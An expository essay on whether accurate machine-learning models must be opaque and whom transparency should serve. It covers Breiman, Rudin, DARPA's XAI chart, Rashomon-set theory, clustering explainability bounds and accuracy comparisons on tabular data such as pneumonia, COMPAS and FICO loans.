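# Must accurate AI models be opaque, and whom should transparency serve?

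## What it means for a model to be opaque, and to whom

A machine-learning model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a loan applicant's income and payment history, into an output, such as the probability that the applicant will default. Developers choose the model's general form rather than writing each rule, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers in it until the outputs fit a large set of past cases. Banks, hospitals and courts use such models when they decide on loans, treatments and bail. Some models are small enough to fit on a sheet of paper, but others contain billions of numbers, and no person can follow how they produce their outputs. Researchers call a model opaque, or a black box, when people cannot follow how it turns inputs into an output, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret.

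The debate about such models is over whether accuracy requires opacity and whom transparency should serve. Many engineers believe that accuracy does require opacity, and that anyone who insists on an understandable model must accept a less accurate one. A system is transparent to people when they can get the information about it that they need for their purpose, and a statistician, a bank manager and a refused applicant have different purposes. Answering the first question does not settle the second, because a model that a statistician can read line by line may still leave the applicant with no idea why the bank turned her down.

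### Complexity, secrecy and training

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, readers' technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from how machine-learning algorithms work and the scale at which they run.

Two standard methods that the statistician Leo Breiman helped to invent show how complexity can make a model opaque. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) recalled studying delays in criminal trials with a decision tree, a chart of questions that sorts cases step by step. He showed the tree to a room of Colorado judges. One branch split off District N, where cases took longer, and as he left he heard one judge tell another that he had always known those people were dragging their feet. The judges had read the model correctly without any training in statistics. Breiman's later method, the random forest,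 grows a hundred or so such trees on altered versions of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Anyone can read a single tree, but Breiman himself called it a Herculean task to work out how the vote came about.

Expertise does not help much when a model is too large to examine. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes what a competent person could understand in principle from what anyone can examine in practice, given the number of weights and connections in a large model. It treats the practical limit as close to certain for models with large training sets, and adds that there will often be a limit in principle too, since the training process forms the patterns without a human author.

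Secrecy can make a simple model just as unreadable. US courts use a commercial tool, COMPAS, to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) concluded from the tool's documentation that experts designed it from surveys, not with a standard machine-learning algorithm, and that it would count as an understandable model if its owner published it. But the formula, she noted, is a trade secret, so a specialist who could understand it has no more access to it than the defendant.

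Opacity caused by a lack of training depends on the reader. Breiman's colleagues in biostatistics told him that doctors can interpret logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. Few of their patients can, so a published equation that is clear to a doctor is still opaque to most patients.

These sources of opacity call for different remedies. Publishing the COMPAS formula would end the secrecy, but publication would not help with a random forest, which is opaque even to an owner who can print every tree. A statistics course would help the patient, but not someone facing a million weights. Complexity is also partly a choice. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that the organisation making the decisions picks the algorithm, and so controls how much technical opacity there is. Since opacity can shield that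 organisation from accountability, the paper advises against taking its claims of unavoidable opacity at face value. How much suspicion is fair depends on how much less accurate a readable alternative would have been.

### Reading a model and explaining one

Researchers use "interpretable" and "explainable" inconsistently. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for ordering explanation methods, finds three usages in the literature: some researchers hold that an interpretable model is explainable by default, others that an explainable model is interpretable by default, and others use the two words interchangeably. The argument here depends on whether a person reads the model itself or a separate account of it. An interpretable model is one whose actual computation a suitably trained person can read and check. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces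 after training. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed.

There is no single test for interpretability. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the longer version of her 2018 paper, held that it differs from field to field. To make a model interpretable, developers usually restrict its form, for example by allowing only a few inputs or by requiring that predicted risk never fall as debt rises.

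For example, a bank might estimate an applicant's risk of default with an additive model, which has one curve for each input. The loan officer finds the applicant's value on each curve and reads off the corresponding number of points.

| Input | Applicant's value | Points from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value, the same for everyone | | −2.0 |
| Yearly income | $42,000 | +0.2 |
| Share of income that goes to debt | 38% | +0.6 |
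| Late payments in the past year | 2 | +0.9 |
| Years in current job | 6 | −0.4 |
| **Sum** | | **−0.7** |

The fixed formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)) then turns the sum *s* into a probability. For *s* = −0.7 this gives 1 / (1 + 2.01), or about 33%. The bank refuses anyone above 25%, so it refuses her. The best-known additive model, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), works in the same way. According to its documentation, InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, each curve acts as a lookup table, and the program adds the values and passes the sum through a "link function", which is the formula above. Some additive models also have curves for pairs of inputs, which add a few terms to the sum.

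Every entry in the table can be checked. If the curve gives +0.3 for one late payment, then with one late payment instead of two, the applicant's sum falls to −1.3 and the risk to 21%, and the bank lends. An auditor can also inspect the whole curve. If the points dropped between three late payments and four, she would suspect a fault in the data and could have it corrected before the next application.

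Now suppose the bank uses a neural network instead. The network passes the same four inputs through two layers of 100 units each and also outputs 33%. It contains 10,701 adjustable numbers. The bank can print them all, and a clerk could repeat the arithmetic by hand, but neither would learn from the printout why the applicant was refused. So the bank adds an explanation tool, which varies the applicant's data slightly, records how the output changes, and reports a summary: late payments 55%, debt 35%, income 10%.

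The summary resembles the table, but it is an estimate of how the network behaves for applicants similar to this one, whereas the table is the calculation itself. If the network counted late payments only when debt takes more than 35% of income, an applicant at 38% could remove the whole penalty for her late payments by paying off a little debt. She could not learn this from the summary, which has no line for the combination of late payments and debt.

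*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls the explanations that come with a readable model "lossless". *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) describes the alternative, post-hoc explanations, as approximations of a system's outputs that have no formal connection to the original model. This is slightly overstated, since many post-hoc methods query the model repeatedly. But a method that uses only inputs and outputs can match the outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them.

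Rudin's example of this is a hypothetical model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history alone. Both correlate with race in the data she worked with, so a summary based on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well but would give a defendant a reason that played no part in the calculation. Rudin thinks ProPublica, a news organisation, made this mistake in 2016 when it fitted a simple model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

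She also argued more broadly that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model, so nobody would need the model. This holds for explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, but a statement about one case can be both short and exactly true. An example is "With one late payment instead of two, the bank would have lent." This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ in a person's data for the outcome to change. The bank can verify it by running the network once more. Such a statement may be all that an applicant wants, but an auditor who has to approve the network for a million applicants will learn very little from it.

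The usual measure for comparing the two models' accuracy is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the bank's model has an AUC of 0.80, it rated the borrower who defaulted as riskier than the one who repaid in 80% of such pairs.

Judging an explanation by its effect on people requires a different measure, calibrated trust, which means relying on a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Following the model when it is wrong is called overreliance. An explanation that only makes loan officers more willing to agree with the model has not made their trust better calibrated, and may have made it worse.

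### Where the trade-off claim came from

The accuracy-interpretability trade-off is the claim that understandable models must be less accurate. Its classic statement is Breiman's 2001 essay, in which he criticized his fellow statisticians. He estimated that 98% of them began by assuming a simple formula for how nature had produced the data, and seldom checked how well that formula predicted new cases. He wanted them to judge models by their predictions. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He called this conflict the "Occam dilemma", after the medieval philosopher associated with the preference for simple theories, and concluded that accuracy generally requires more complex methods.

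Breiman advised going for accuracy first and trying to understand the reasons afterwards. Readers who cite only the grades tend to miss the second half of this advice. He thought the real aim was reliable information about how inputs relate to outcomes, and that an accurate black box could supply it if the analyst probed it from outside, for instance by scrambling one input and measuring how much worse the predictions became. So the same essay contains both the trade-off claim and an early case for post-hoc explanation.

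The chart that made the claim famous appeared fifteen years later. In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI. In the call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA 2016), the agency asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. The next day the programme's manager, David Gunning, briefed would-be applicants. In his slides, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning 2016), he plotted more than a dozen techniques on a chart of accuracy against explainability. He placed deep learning at the accurate but hard-to-explain end and decision trees at the explainable but inaccurate end.

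This chart is not based on any measurements. It has no units and refers to no dataset, and the word "notional" appears on the slide. Gunning and Aha printed a version of it in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) and again called it notional. Despite the tension between performance and explainability, DARPA wanted methods that would be easier to explain at a high level of performance. It invited work on three lines: deep networks with more explainable internal features, models that are readable from the start, and tools that infer an approximate explanation for any black box.

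Rudin criticized the chart and called it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She objected that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no scale, and she questioned whether it would be fair to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. She argued that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on data with meaningful, named inputs. Interpretability may even raise accuracy, she added, because people who can read a model find and correct mistakes in their data. She based another argument on the Rashomon set, which is all the models in a class whose error is within a small margin of the best one's. If that set is large, she argued, it probably includes a readable model. She therefore urged policymakers not to accept black boxes for high-stakes decisions without a serious attempt at an interpretable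 model. She allowed that some applications might need a black box, but she had not yet come across any.

A single dataset on which a readable model matches the best black box is enough to refute the claim that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and readability. But it doesn't show how often readable models are less accurate, by how much, or on what kinds of data.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) suggested that Breiman saw a conflict because he counted only linear formulas and the decision trees of his day as simple. His algorithm built trees by rules of thumb, and the computers of 1984 could not search for the best small tree. Rudin also distinguished noisy problems, where identical inputs can lead to different outcomes, as in predicting re-arrest, from problems where the input determines the answer, as in recognizing a chair in a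 photograph. Her claim that the trade-off vanishes applies to noisy problems, especially those with data in rows and named columns. She grants that enormously complex neural networks dominate in vision and language.

Whether models must trade accuracy for interpretability is still disputed. *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the trade-off as contentious. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) reports that people widely assume it, and that organisations believe they must either add an explainer to a strong black-box model or accept lower accuracy as an "interpretability tax". The paper denies that the trade-off is fundamental.

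### Three audiences and what each has to decide

DARPA's programme was for end users who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst sifting recommendations or an operator sending out an autonomous vehicle. The agency wanted these people to "appropriately trust" their systems. Gunning and Aha described the goal as a user who can judge when to trust a system and when to doubt it, which is also called calibrated trust. But a loan applicant or a defendant is not an end user, because someone else uses the system to help make decisions about them.

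In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the philosopher Carlos Zednik (2019) built a general account on this difference in roles, treating opacity as a lack of the knowledge a person needs for a particular role. In his example of a loan system, a bank teller has to know to enter the date of birth with the year first, or the outputs will be meaningless. Applicants have to know what personal data the bank stores, or they cannot exercise their right to information under European data protection law. Neither needs to know the network's weights. Zednik acknowledged that some commentators instead think opacity hinders only a system's creators in their work.

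Three broad audiences cover most cases. Experts are the developers, auditors and regulators' technical staff who decide whether a model is sound enough to use and what needs fixing. For the bank's additive model, they would want every curve, the training data and the AUC. If the model is a network, they need tests that compensate for not being able to read its computation.

A deployer is the organisation that uses a system in its own work, as distinct from the developer that built it. Its managers decide whether to adopt the system, and its staff decide, case by case, whether to follow it. They may most need to know what the model leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to do that themselves. Knowing this is probably more useful to a judge than having the full formula, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know it.

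Affected people are those whom a system's output helps others make decisions about, usually without their having used the system themselves. They have to decide whether to accept the outcome, contest it, or change something and try again. They are also well placed to catch errors in the input data. COMPAS takes more than 130 entries per person, and Rudin noted that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all surveys will contain a mistake. With exactly 130 entries and independent errors, the figure is 73%. The defendant may be the only person who can tell that a date or a past offence is wrong, and can do so only if someone shows him the entries.

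*Performance, Opaqueness, Consequences, and Assumptions* (2022), a set of questions for people planning a machine-learning system, asks which stakeholders need explanations. It gives the physician, the patient and the auditor as medical examples, and warns that stakeholders usually include more than users and developers. Stakeholders' interests can also conflict. Rudin observed that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if a simple public model did the same job. The seller gains from secrecy and the deployer may gain from a decision that is hard to challenge, while the applicant, who had no say in choosing the model, is harmed by a mistake.

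## Mathematical arguments about whether simple models can be as accurate

Rudin's claim that a large Rashomon set probably includes a readable model has a mathematical version. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, worked out conditions under which it is true. They start with a class of models *F*, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and a set of training data. The loss *L*(*f*) is the average penalty for the mistakes that model *f* makes on that data. For yes-or-no predictions it is usually the share of wrong answers. If *f*₀ is the model with the lowest loss in the class, the Rashomon set is

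*R*(*F*, θ) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*₀) + θ }

The analyst chooses the margin θ. If the best tree gets 20% of cases wrong and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every tree that gets at most 21% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set, which for a finite class is the number of models in *R*(*F*, θ) divided by the number in *F*.

### From many good models to a simple one

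The argument requires two classes of models, a complex one and a simpler one inside it. The complex class might contain all linear formulas, and the simpler class only those with a few whole-number weights, like the scorecards that doctors add up by hand. The distance between two models measures how much their outputs differ across the possible inputs.

The argument then assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning that two models a distance δ apart differ in loss by at most *K*δ for some constant *K*. It also assumes that the simple class approximates the complex one closely, meaning that every good complex model has a simple model within δ of it.

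Suppose the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a ball of radius δ, meaning some model together with every model within δ of it. By the second assumption, there is a simple model within δ of the ball's centre. That simple model is in the ball, so it belongs to the Rashomon set and is nearly as accurate as the best complex model. If the set contains ten separate balls of this radius, it contains at least ten different simple models.

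The assumption that matters most is that a simple model closely approximates the best complex one. If it does, it is in the Rashomon set whatever the set's size, and a large set is needed only to make up for a rough approximation. Suppose, for illustration, that the lowest loss is 0.200, θ is 0.020 and *K* is 1. If the best complex model has a simple neighbour at a distance of 0.015, the neighbour's loss is at most 0.215, which is under the limit of 0.220, so the neighbour is in the set. If the nearest simple model is 0.100 away, its loss could be as high as 0.300, and it is certain to be in the set only if the set extends that far.

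Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, defend the approximation assumption as reasonable. They argue that shallow trees approximate deeper ones, and that any boosted ensemble (many small trees whose outputs a program adds up) is equivalent to a single deeper tree. But that tree may be far too deep to read. Semenova and colleagues list a standard result that illustrates the problem. If a model divides the space of inputs into *N* regions and gives one answer in each, its error in imitating a smooth function of *d* inputs is at most proportional to *N*^(−1/*d*). Halving that limit takes 2^*d* times as many regions, which is 16 times as many for the four inputs of the bank's model and about a million times as many for twenty inputs. For an image with hundreds of pixels, the guarantee is useless. A small tree can still do well if the outcome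 depends on only a few of the inputs, which is more plausible for a loan than for a photograph.

The size of the set is also hard to interpret. Semenova and colleagues considered an artificial case in which the simple class is a random sample of the complex one. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a sample of 526 will almost certainly include a good one. They then estimated the share of good models among trees of depth seven on 38 public tabular datasets, and the shares they called large were around 10^−37 percent. At that rate, a random sample would need more than 10^38 models to be likely to include a good one. The share is so small partly because a tree of that depth has 128 leaves, and there are about 3 × 10^38 ways to label them yes or no, nearly all of them absurd. The share may help to compare datasets, but its absolute size is little guide to whether a simple model exists.

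Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are not easy to verify. As an indirect check, they suggest running several very different algorithms and seeing whether they perform alike. On every dataset with a large ratio, five algorithms ranging from logistic regression to random forests came within about 5% of one another. But similar performance sometimes occurred with small ratios too. Their margin was also generous, since they counted a tree as good if its accuracy was within five percentage points of the best algorithm's, and few banks would treat 75% and 80% accuracy as equal.

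### What a test can detect

Treating two models as equally accurate is easier to defend when the difference between them is too small for the test data to detect. Suppose a bank tests a model on 1,000 past cases and it gets about 80% right. The standard error, or the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If a second model gets 79% right, the gap is smaller than the standard error of either score, so the bank has no good reason to prefer the first.

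The bank can measure the gap somewhat more precisely by testing both models on the same cases and counting only the cases where they disagree. If they disagree on 40 of the 1,000, the standard error of the gap falls to about 0.6 points. A one-point gap, with one model right on 25 of the 40 and the other on 15, would still be inconclusive. With 100,000 test cases, the standard error of a single score is about 0.13 points, and a one-point gap would be clear.

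So whether two models count as equally good depends on how much data the tester has. A gap too small to detect can still matter, since one percentage point of accuracy across a million applicants is 10,000 decisions. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports an extreme case from medical imaging, in which breast ultrasound models differed in accuracy by up to 16%, yet statistical tests could not establish that any was better than another. Such a result is a reason to collect more data before concluding that the models are equivalent.

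### Noise as a reason for simple models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that so many datasets allow many good models because of noise, meaning chance in the outcomes. For example, whether someone commits another crime within two years of leaving prison depends partly on whether they find a job, which nobody knows on the day of release. The paper traces four steps from this kind of chance to simpler models.

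1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases, and chance then flips 20% of the outcomes. The error rate becomes 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 26%. The variance of the error on a single case, *e*(1 − *e*) for an error rate *e*, rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. More variance allows a larger gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new cases. The main term in the paper's bound on this gap is proportional to σ/√*n*, where σ² is the variance and *n* is the number of training cases.
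3. An analyst who checks models on held-out data notices the gap and switches to a simpler class. When the researchers added noise to four datasets, this kind of checking led to shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is good, because extra complexity adds bad models faster than good ones. The researchers proved this for decision trees under two assumptions and observed it in 19 datasets. By the earlier argument, an even simpler model may then exist among the good ones.

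They also flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets and counted the good trees of depth four directly. On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise. They concede that the evidence connecting noise to large Rashomon sets comes mostly from experiments like this one, and that they lack tight theoretical bounds.

The path has two weak points. First, the pressure to simplify in the second and third steps comes from limited data. With a hundred times as many cases, σ/√*n* falls to a tenth, and the analyst can use a more complex model. Second, the third step leads only to a model simpler than the one the analyst began with. With boosted ensembles, noise reduced the best number of trees, but the smaller ensemble may still be impossible to read.

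Rudin uses the path to explain why neural networks have transformed image recognition but "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. She writes that she learned this while predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from records going back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression, and power engineers, who could understand the regression, helped her team correct the data. She considers language, like recognizing a chair, a problem in which the input determines the answer.

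Predicting language is not a noise-free problem if "noise-free" means that the input determines the outcome. After the words "she poured herself a cup of", the next word may be "tea" or "coffee", and no model can predict which with certainty. The next word is noisy in the same sense that loan default is, yet large networks predict the next word far better than any model that fits on a page.

Noise and complexity are separate properties, and a prediction problem can have either, both or neither. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of an outcome given the input *x*. A problem is noisy if *p*(*x*) is often far from both 0 and 1. It is complex if no small model can closely approximate how *p*(*x*) varies with *x*.

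| | Input nearly settles the outcome | Outcome remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **A small model can follow the pattern** | Telling a handwritten 0 from a 1 | Loan default, re-arrest |
| **No known small model can** | Recognizing a chair | Predicting the next word |

Rudin and colleagues point out that handwritten digits are an exception. The standard collection of digits has little noise, but almost any method does well on it because the classes lie far apart, so a problem can have many good models without noise. Rudin states two conditions, enough noise and a simple class of models that can represent the complex class well. The example of language suggests that the second condition decides whether a simple model can be as accurate, and that noise mainly helps when data is scarce. A problem can have plenty of noise and no good small model, so knowing that an outcome is uncertain is not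 enough to conclude that a readable model will match a complex one.

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, studied the approximation condition separately. They take a fixed classifier, such as a trained network, and a stock of simple yes-or-no questions, and work out how deep a decision tree made of those questions must be to imitate the classifier. If the stock is not too rich, they proved, there are only three possibilities:

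- For some data, no tree can imitate the classifier as accurately as one likes.
- Trees can imitate it to any accuracy, but no limit on their depth holds for all data.
- A single fixed depth is enough for all data and every level of accuracy.

In their main example, the classifier labels points inside a circle as positive. A tree that tests only a point's height cannot reproduce this classifier, because points at the same height may be inside or outside the circle. A tree that makes straight cuts at any angle can, but the researchers expect it to need more and more cuts as the data concentrates closer to the circle's edge. If an empty band surrounds the circle, a polygon with a fixed number of sides fits into the band, so a tree of fixed depth can separate the points perfectly. The digits are similar, because wide gaps between the classes leave room for a crude boundary. However, a fixed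 depth can still be large, and a tree of depth 40 would be no use to a reader.

### When restricting the model costs accuracy

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) defines the trade-off in terms of the same sets, saying that it arises when no accurate model is interpretable. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) used standard learning theory to work out when to expect this trade-off. They left interpretability undefined and assumed only that someone has marked some of the models in a class as interpretable, and that the learning algorithm must choose from those.

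A trained model's error then has two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. The estimation error is the additional error from choosing a model using limited data. Restricting the class can never reduce the approximation error, because the best model in a subset cannot beat the best in the whole class. But it often reduces the estimation error, since a smaller class offers fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the data. The total error falls only if the estimation error drops by more than the approximation error rises, as in this invented example, where the estimation error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training cases.

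| | Complex class | Readable class |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 18% | 20% |
| Estimation error with 1,000 cases | 5% | 2% |
| **Total with 1,000 cases** | **23%** | **22%** |
| Estimation error with 100,000 cases | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| **Total with 100,000 cases** | **18.5%** | **20.2%** |

The readable class is more accurate with little data and less accurate with a lot, although the problem and the two classes are the same. The theory therefore does not show whether there is a trade-off between accuracy and readability in general. The crucial quantity is the difference in approximation error, which is two points in this example and can be found only by measuring it on real data.

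Dziugaite and colleagues note a result that helps to explain why complex models succeed on problems like the chair. If a class contains a model with almost no error, the class's estimation error can shrink in proportion to *C*/*m* instead of √(*C*/*m*), where *C* measures the capacity of the class and *m* is the number of training cases. Ignoring constants, a *C*/*m* of 0.01 would give an estimation error of 1% instead of 10%. Complexity may therefore add much less error when the input determines the answer.

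The analysis treats the training data as given, so it leaves out data corrections like those the power engineers made possible in Rudin's manhole project.

A second group of results concerns clustering, in which a program sorts data into groups without labelled outcomes. A supermarket might divide its customers into *k* groups this way. The usual methods, *k*-means and *k*-medians, choose *k* centres so that the total distance from customers to their nearest centre is as small as possible (*k*-means squares the distances first). The borders between groups can depend on every feature at once, which makes it hard to explain why a customer belongs to a group.

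Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, required the groups to be defined by a small decision tree with one leaf per group, where each question compares a single feature with a threshold. They called the unavoidable increase in total distance the "price of explainability". For two groups, one question is enough to keep the total distance within 2 times the optimum for *k*-medians and 4 times for *k*-means. For more groups, they proved that the worst-case increase must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of groups.

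Gupta, Pittu and colleagues nearly settled the question for *k*-medians in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (2023). They showed that the price is at most 1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*k* − 1)), which is about 3.1 for five groups and 6.2 for a hundred. They also constructed data on which no tree of this kind has a price much below ln *k*. For *k*-means the price is much higher, between a multiple of *k* and a multiple of *k* ln ln *k*. According to the paper *SpEx* (2025), these are still the best general bounds.

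This trade-off between quality and readability is proven, but its scope is narrow. The bounds apply to the worst possible data, and Gupta and colleagues note that practical data often allows good trees. The bounds also concern the distance of points from a centre rather than the rate of wrong predictions. There is also no noise in the outcome that could hide the difference between a simple grouping and the best one.

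A simple model should similarly lose accuracy when it has to imitate a complicated function that is already fixed. Rudin and colleagues agree, expecting a trade-off when a simple model approximates a chosen black box but not when it predicts noisy outcomes directly. If they are right, the bank's summary of its neural network could match the network poorly even if an additive model trained on the same loans were just as accurate as the network.

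### Finding the simple model and reading it

Even when a good simple model provably exists, a standard algorithm may fail to find it. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example with two clumps of 500 points each, side by side, and two stray points far above them. The best tree first separates the stray points from the clumps, then separates the clumps from each other. But ID3, a standard algorithm, chooses each split for its immediate benefit, so it separates the clumps first. That split also separates the stray points from each other, and one of them must end up in a group with a clump. The resulting tree gets worse without limit as the stray points move farther away.

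A cleverer algorithm would solve that example, but for some problems no efficient algorithm may exist. Dziugaite and colleagues describe rules made of three lists of conditions, where a case qualifies if it meets every condition on at least one list. A bank could print such a rule in its leaflet. But even when a perfect rule of this kind exists, no algorithm can reliably find one in reasonable time unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. An efficient method does exist if the program can instead write the rule as a long series of three-part "or" statements that must all be true. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are 64,000 such statements to choose from. The resulting rule can give the same answers, but people may no longer be able to read it.

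Clustering has a similar obstacle. A simple method that picks thresholds at random meets the bound for *k*-medians on average. But Gupta and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a tree whose total distance from points to their cluster centers is within about ½ ln *k* times that of the best tree.

These results concern the hardest cases, and ordinary tables of data are often much easier. Using lending data with 23 features from the credit-scoring company FICO, Rudin and colleagues found an accurate seven-leaf tree in 8.1 seconds and an additive model in 3.15 seconds. Other programs can list every good small tree for a dataset, usually within minutes. By contrast, CART, Breiman's tree algorithm from 1984, rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set. One of the modern programs saves time by trying only the questions that a boosted ensemble uses, so an opaque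 model can help in the search for a readable one.

None of these proofs addresses whether a person would understand the result. Semenova and colleagues count a model as simple if it comes from a smaller or less flexible class, and Bressan and colleagues measure simplicity by the depth of a tree. Rudin's own, more practical standard is that the model should fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. *SpEx* calls the definition of explainability in clustering an open-ended question. It notes that a richer kind of tree can reproduce any *k*-means grouping exactly but is arguably less explainable.

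Even the small trees can take a lot of work to read. Suppose nine customers each bought one product that nobody else bought, and a tenth bought nothing. A tree that puts each of the ten in a separate group needs a question about each of the nine products, and the customer who bought nothing has to answer all nine, which is still manageable. A tree of depth 20 can have more than a million leaves, too many for an auditor to read through, though a refused applicant could still follow the twenty questions that led to her refusal.

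## Accuracy comparisons on tabular data

Only measurements on real data can settle how much accuracy a readable model gives up. Researchers have made most of these measurements on tabular data, which is arranged in rows and named columns, such as patient records or loan applications. The best-known case comes from a hospital project in the 1990s.

### Pneumonia, re-arrest, loans and manholes

In the mid-1990s, a group of US researchers tested several methods of predicting from patient records which pneumonia patients were likely to die. They wanted hospitals to be able to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

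Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but a hospital that relied on the pattern in the records would have sent asthma patients home.

Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, and his colleagues told this story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The network had learned from the same records, so it had probably picked up the same pattern. The team knew about the asthma pattern and could have corrected for it. But they worried that the network might have learned similar patterns that no rule had revealed, so they chose logistic regression, although its AUC was nine points lower.

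Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault. The asthma patients in the test records had also been in intensive care, so a model that treats asthma as protective predicts their outcomes better than a corrected one. Correcting the model therefore lowers its measured AUC, even though it makes the model safer.

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with additive models and the records of 14,199 patients.

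| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted ensemble | 0.849 |
| Additive model, one curve per input | 0.854 |
| Additive model with some pairs of inputs | 0.858 |

The additive model also associated asthma with lower risk, but this time doctors could see the term and remove it. The readable models scored slightly higher than the opaque ones, and the best and worst models differed by only 1.5 points. Logistic regression scored seven points higher than in the 1990s. The set-ups differed, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the increase suggests how much a comparison can depend on how carefully the simpler model is built.

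The second standard example is predicting re-arrest, as done by COMPAS, a tool that Wisconsin's highest court allowed in sentencing in 2016. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018) used a program to find the best short list of rules for predicting re-arrest within two years, based on ProPublica's records of some 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts re-arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no re-arrest for everyone else. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, and both are right in roughly two cases out of three.

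Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, got a similar result with a formula that uses only age and the number of prior convictions. It was right about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. COMPAS is secret rather than complex, so its failure to beat three rules is weak evidence about complex models. But Dressel and Farid also trained a more flexible, nonlinear model on seven inputs, and it did no better than COMPAS. Chance plays a large part in whether someone is re-arrested, and this data held no further patterns that a more complex model could use.

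In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released data on about 10,000 applicants for home-equity credit and held a competition. FICO asked entrants to train a black-box model to predict who would fall seriously behind on payments, and then explain the model. Rudin's team instead entered a readable model, which sorts the 23 inputs into ten groups, computes a risk score for each group and combines the ten scores. Readable and opaque models both get roughly 72 to 74% of cases right on this data, so the team lost almost no accuracy by using a readable one.

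Much of the data in Rudin's manhole project came from free-text notes that the power company's dispatchers typed during emergencies, and her team had to turn the notes into numbers before any model could use them. Engineers could read the team's logistic regression, so they noticed when a factor's weight made no sense and traced the problem to a mistake in that processing. Benchmark scores don't measure this kind of gain because nobody goes back to repair the data.

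Researchers who favour readable models chose most of these examples, and four problems cannot show what usually happens.

### Comparisons across many datasets

The largest review of published comparisons is from medicine. *A Systematic Review Shows No Performance Benefit of Machine Learning over Logistic Regression for Clinical Prediction Models* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 studies with 282 comparisons between logistic regression and methods such as random forests and neural networks. It measures differences in performance on the scale ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)), which magnifies differences between AUCs near 1.

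They then sorted the comparisons by risk of bias. A comparison counted as high-risk if, for example, the researchers had given the two methods different inputs or had not made clear how they tested them. In the 145 comparisons at low risk, the average difference was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18. In the 137 at high risk, machine learning led by 0.34. Starting from an AUC of 0.75, that lead means a rise to about 0.81, so careless comparisons had produced an apparent gain of about 0.06.

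The interval around zero is fairly wide. From the same starting point, it runs from about 0.71 to 0.78, so the data are compatible with an average gain of two points for machine learning. The median study had only 1,250 patients, and a simple model is at the least disadvantage when there are few cases. The review also predates the models that now lead on tabular data.

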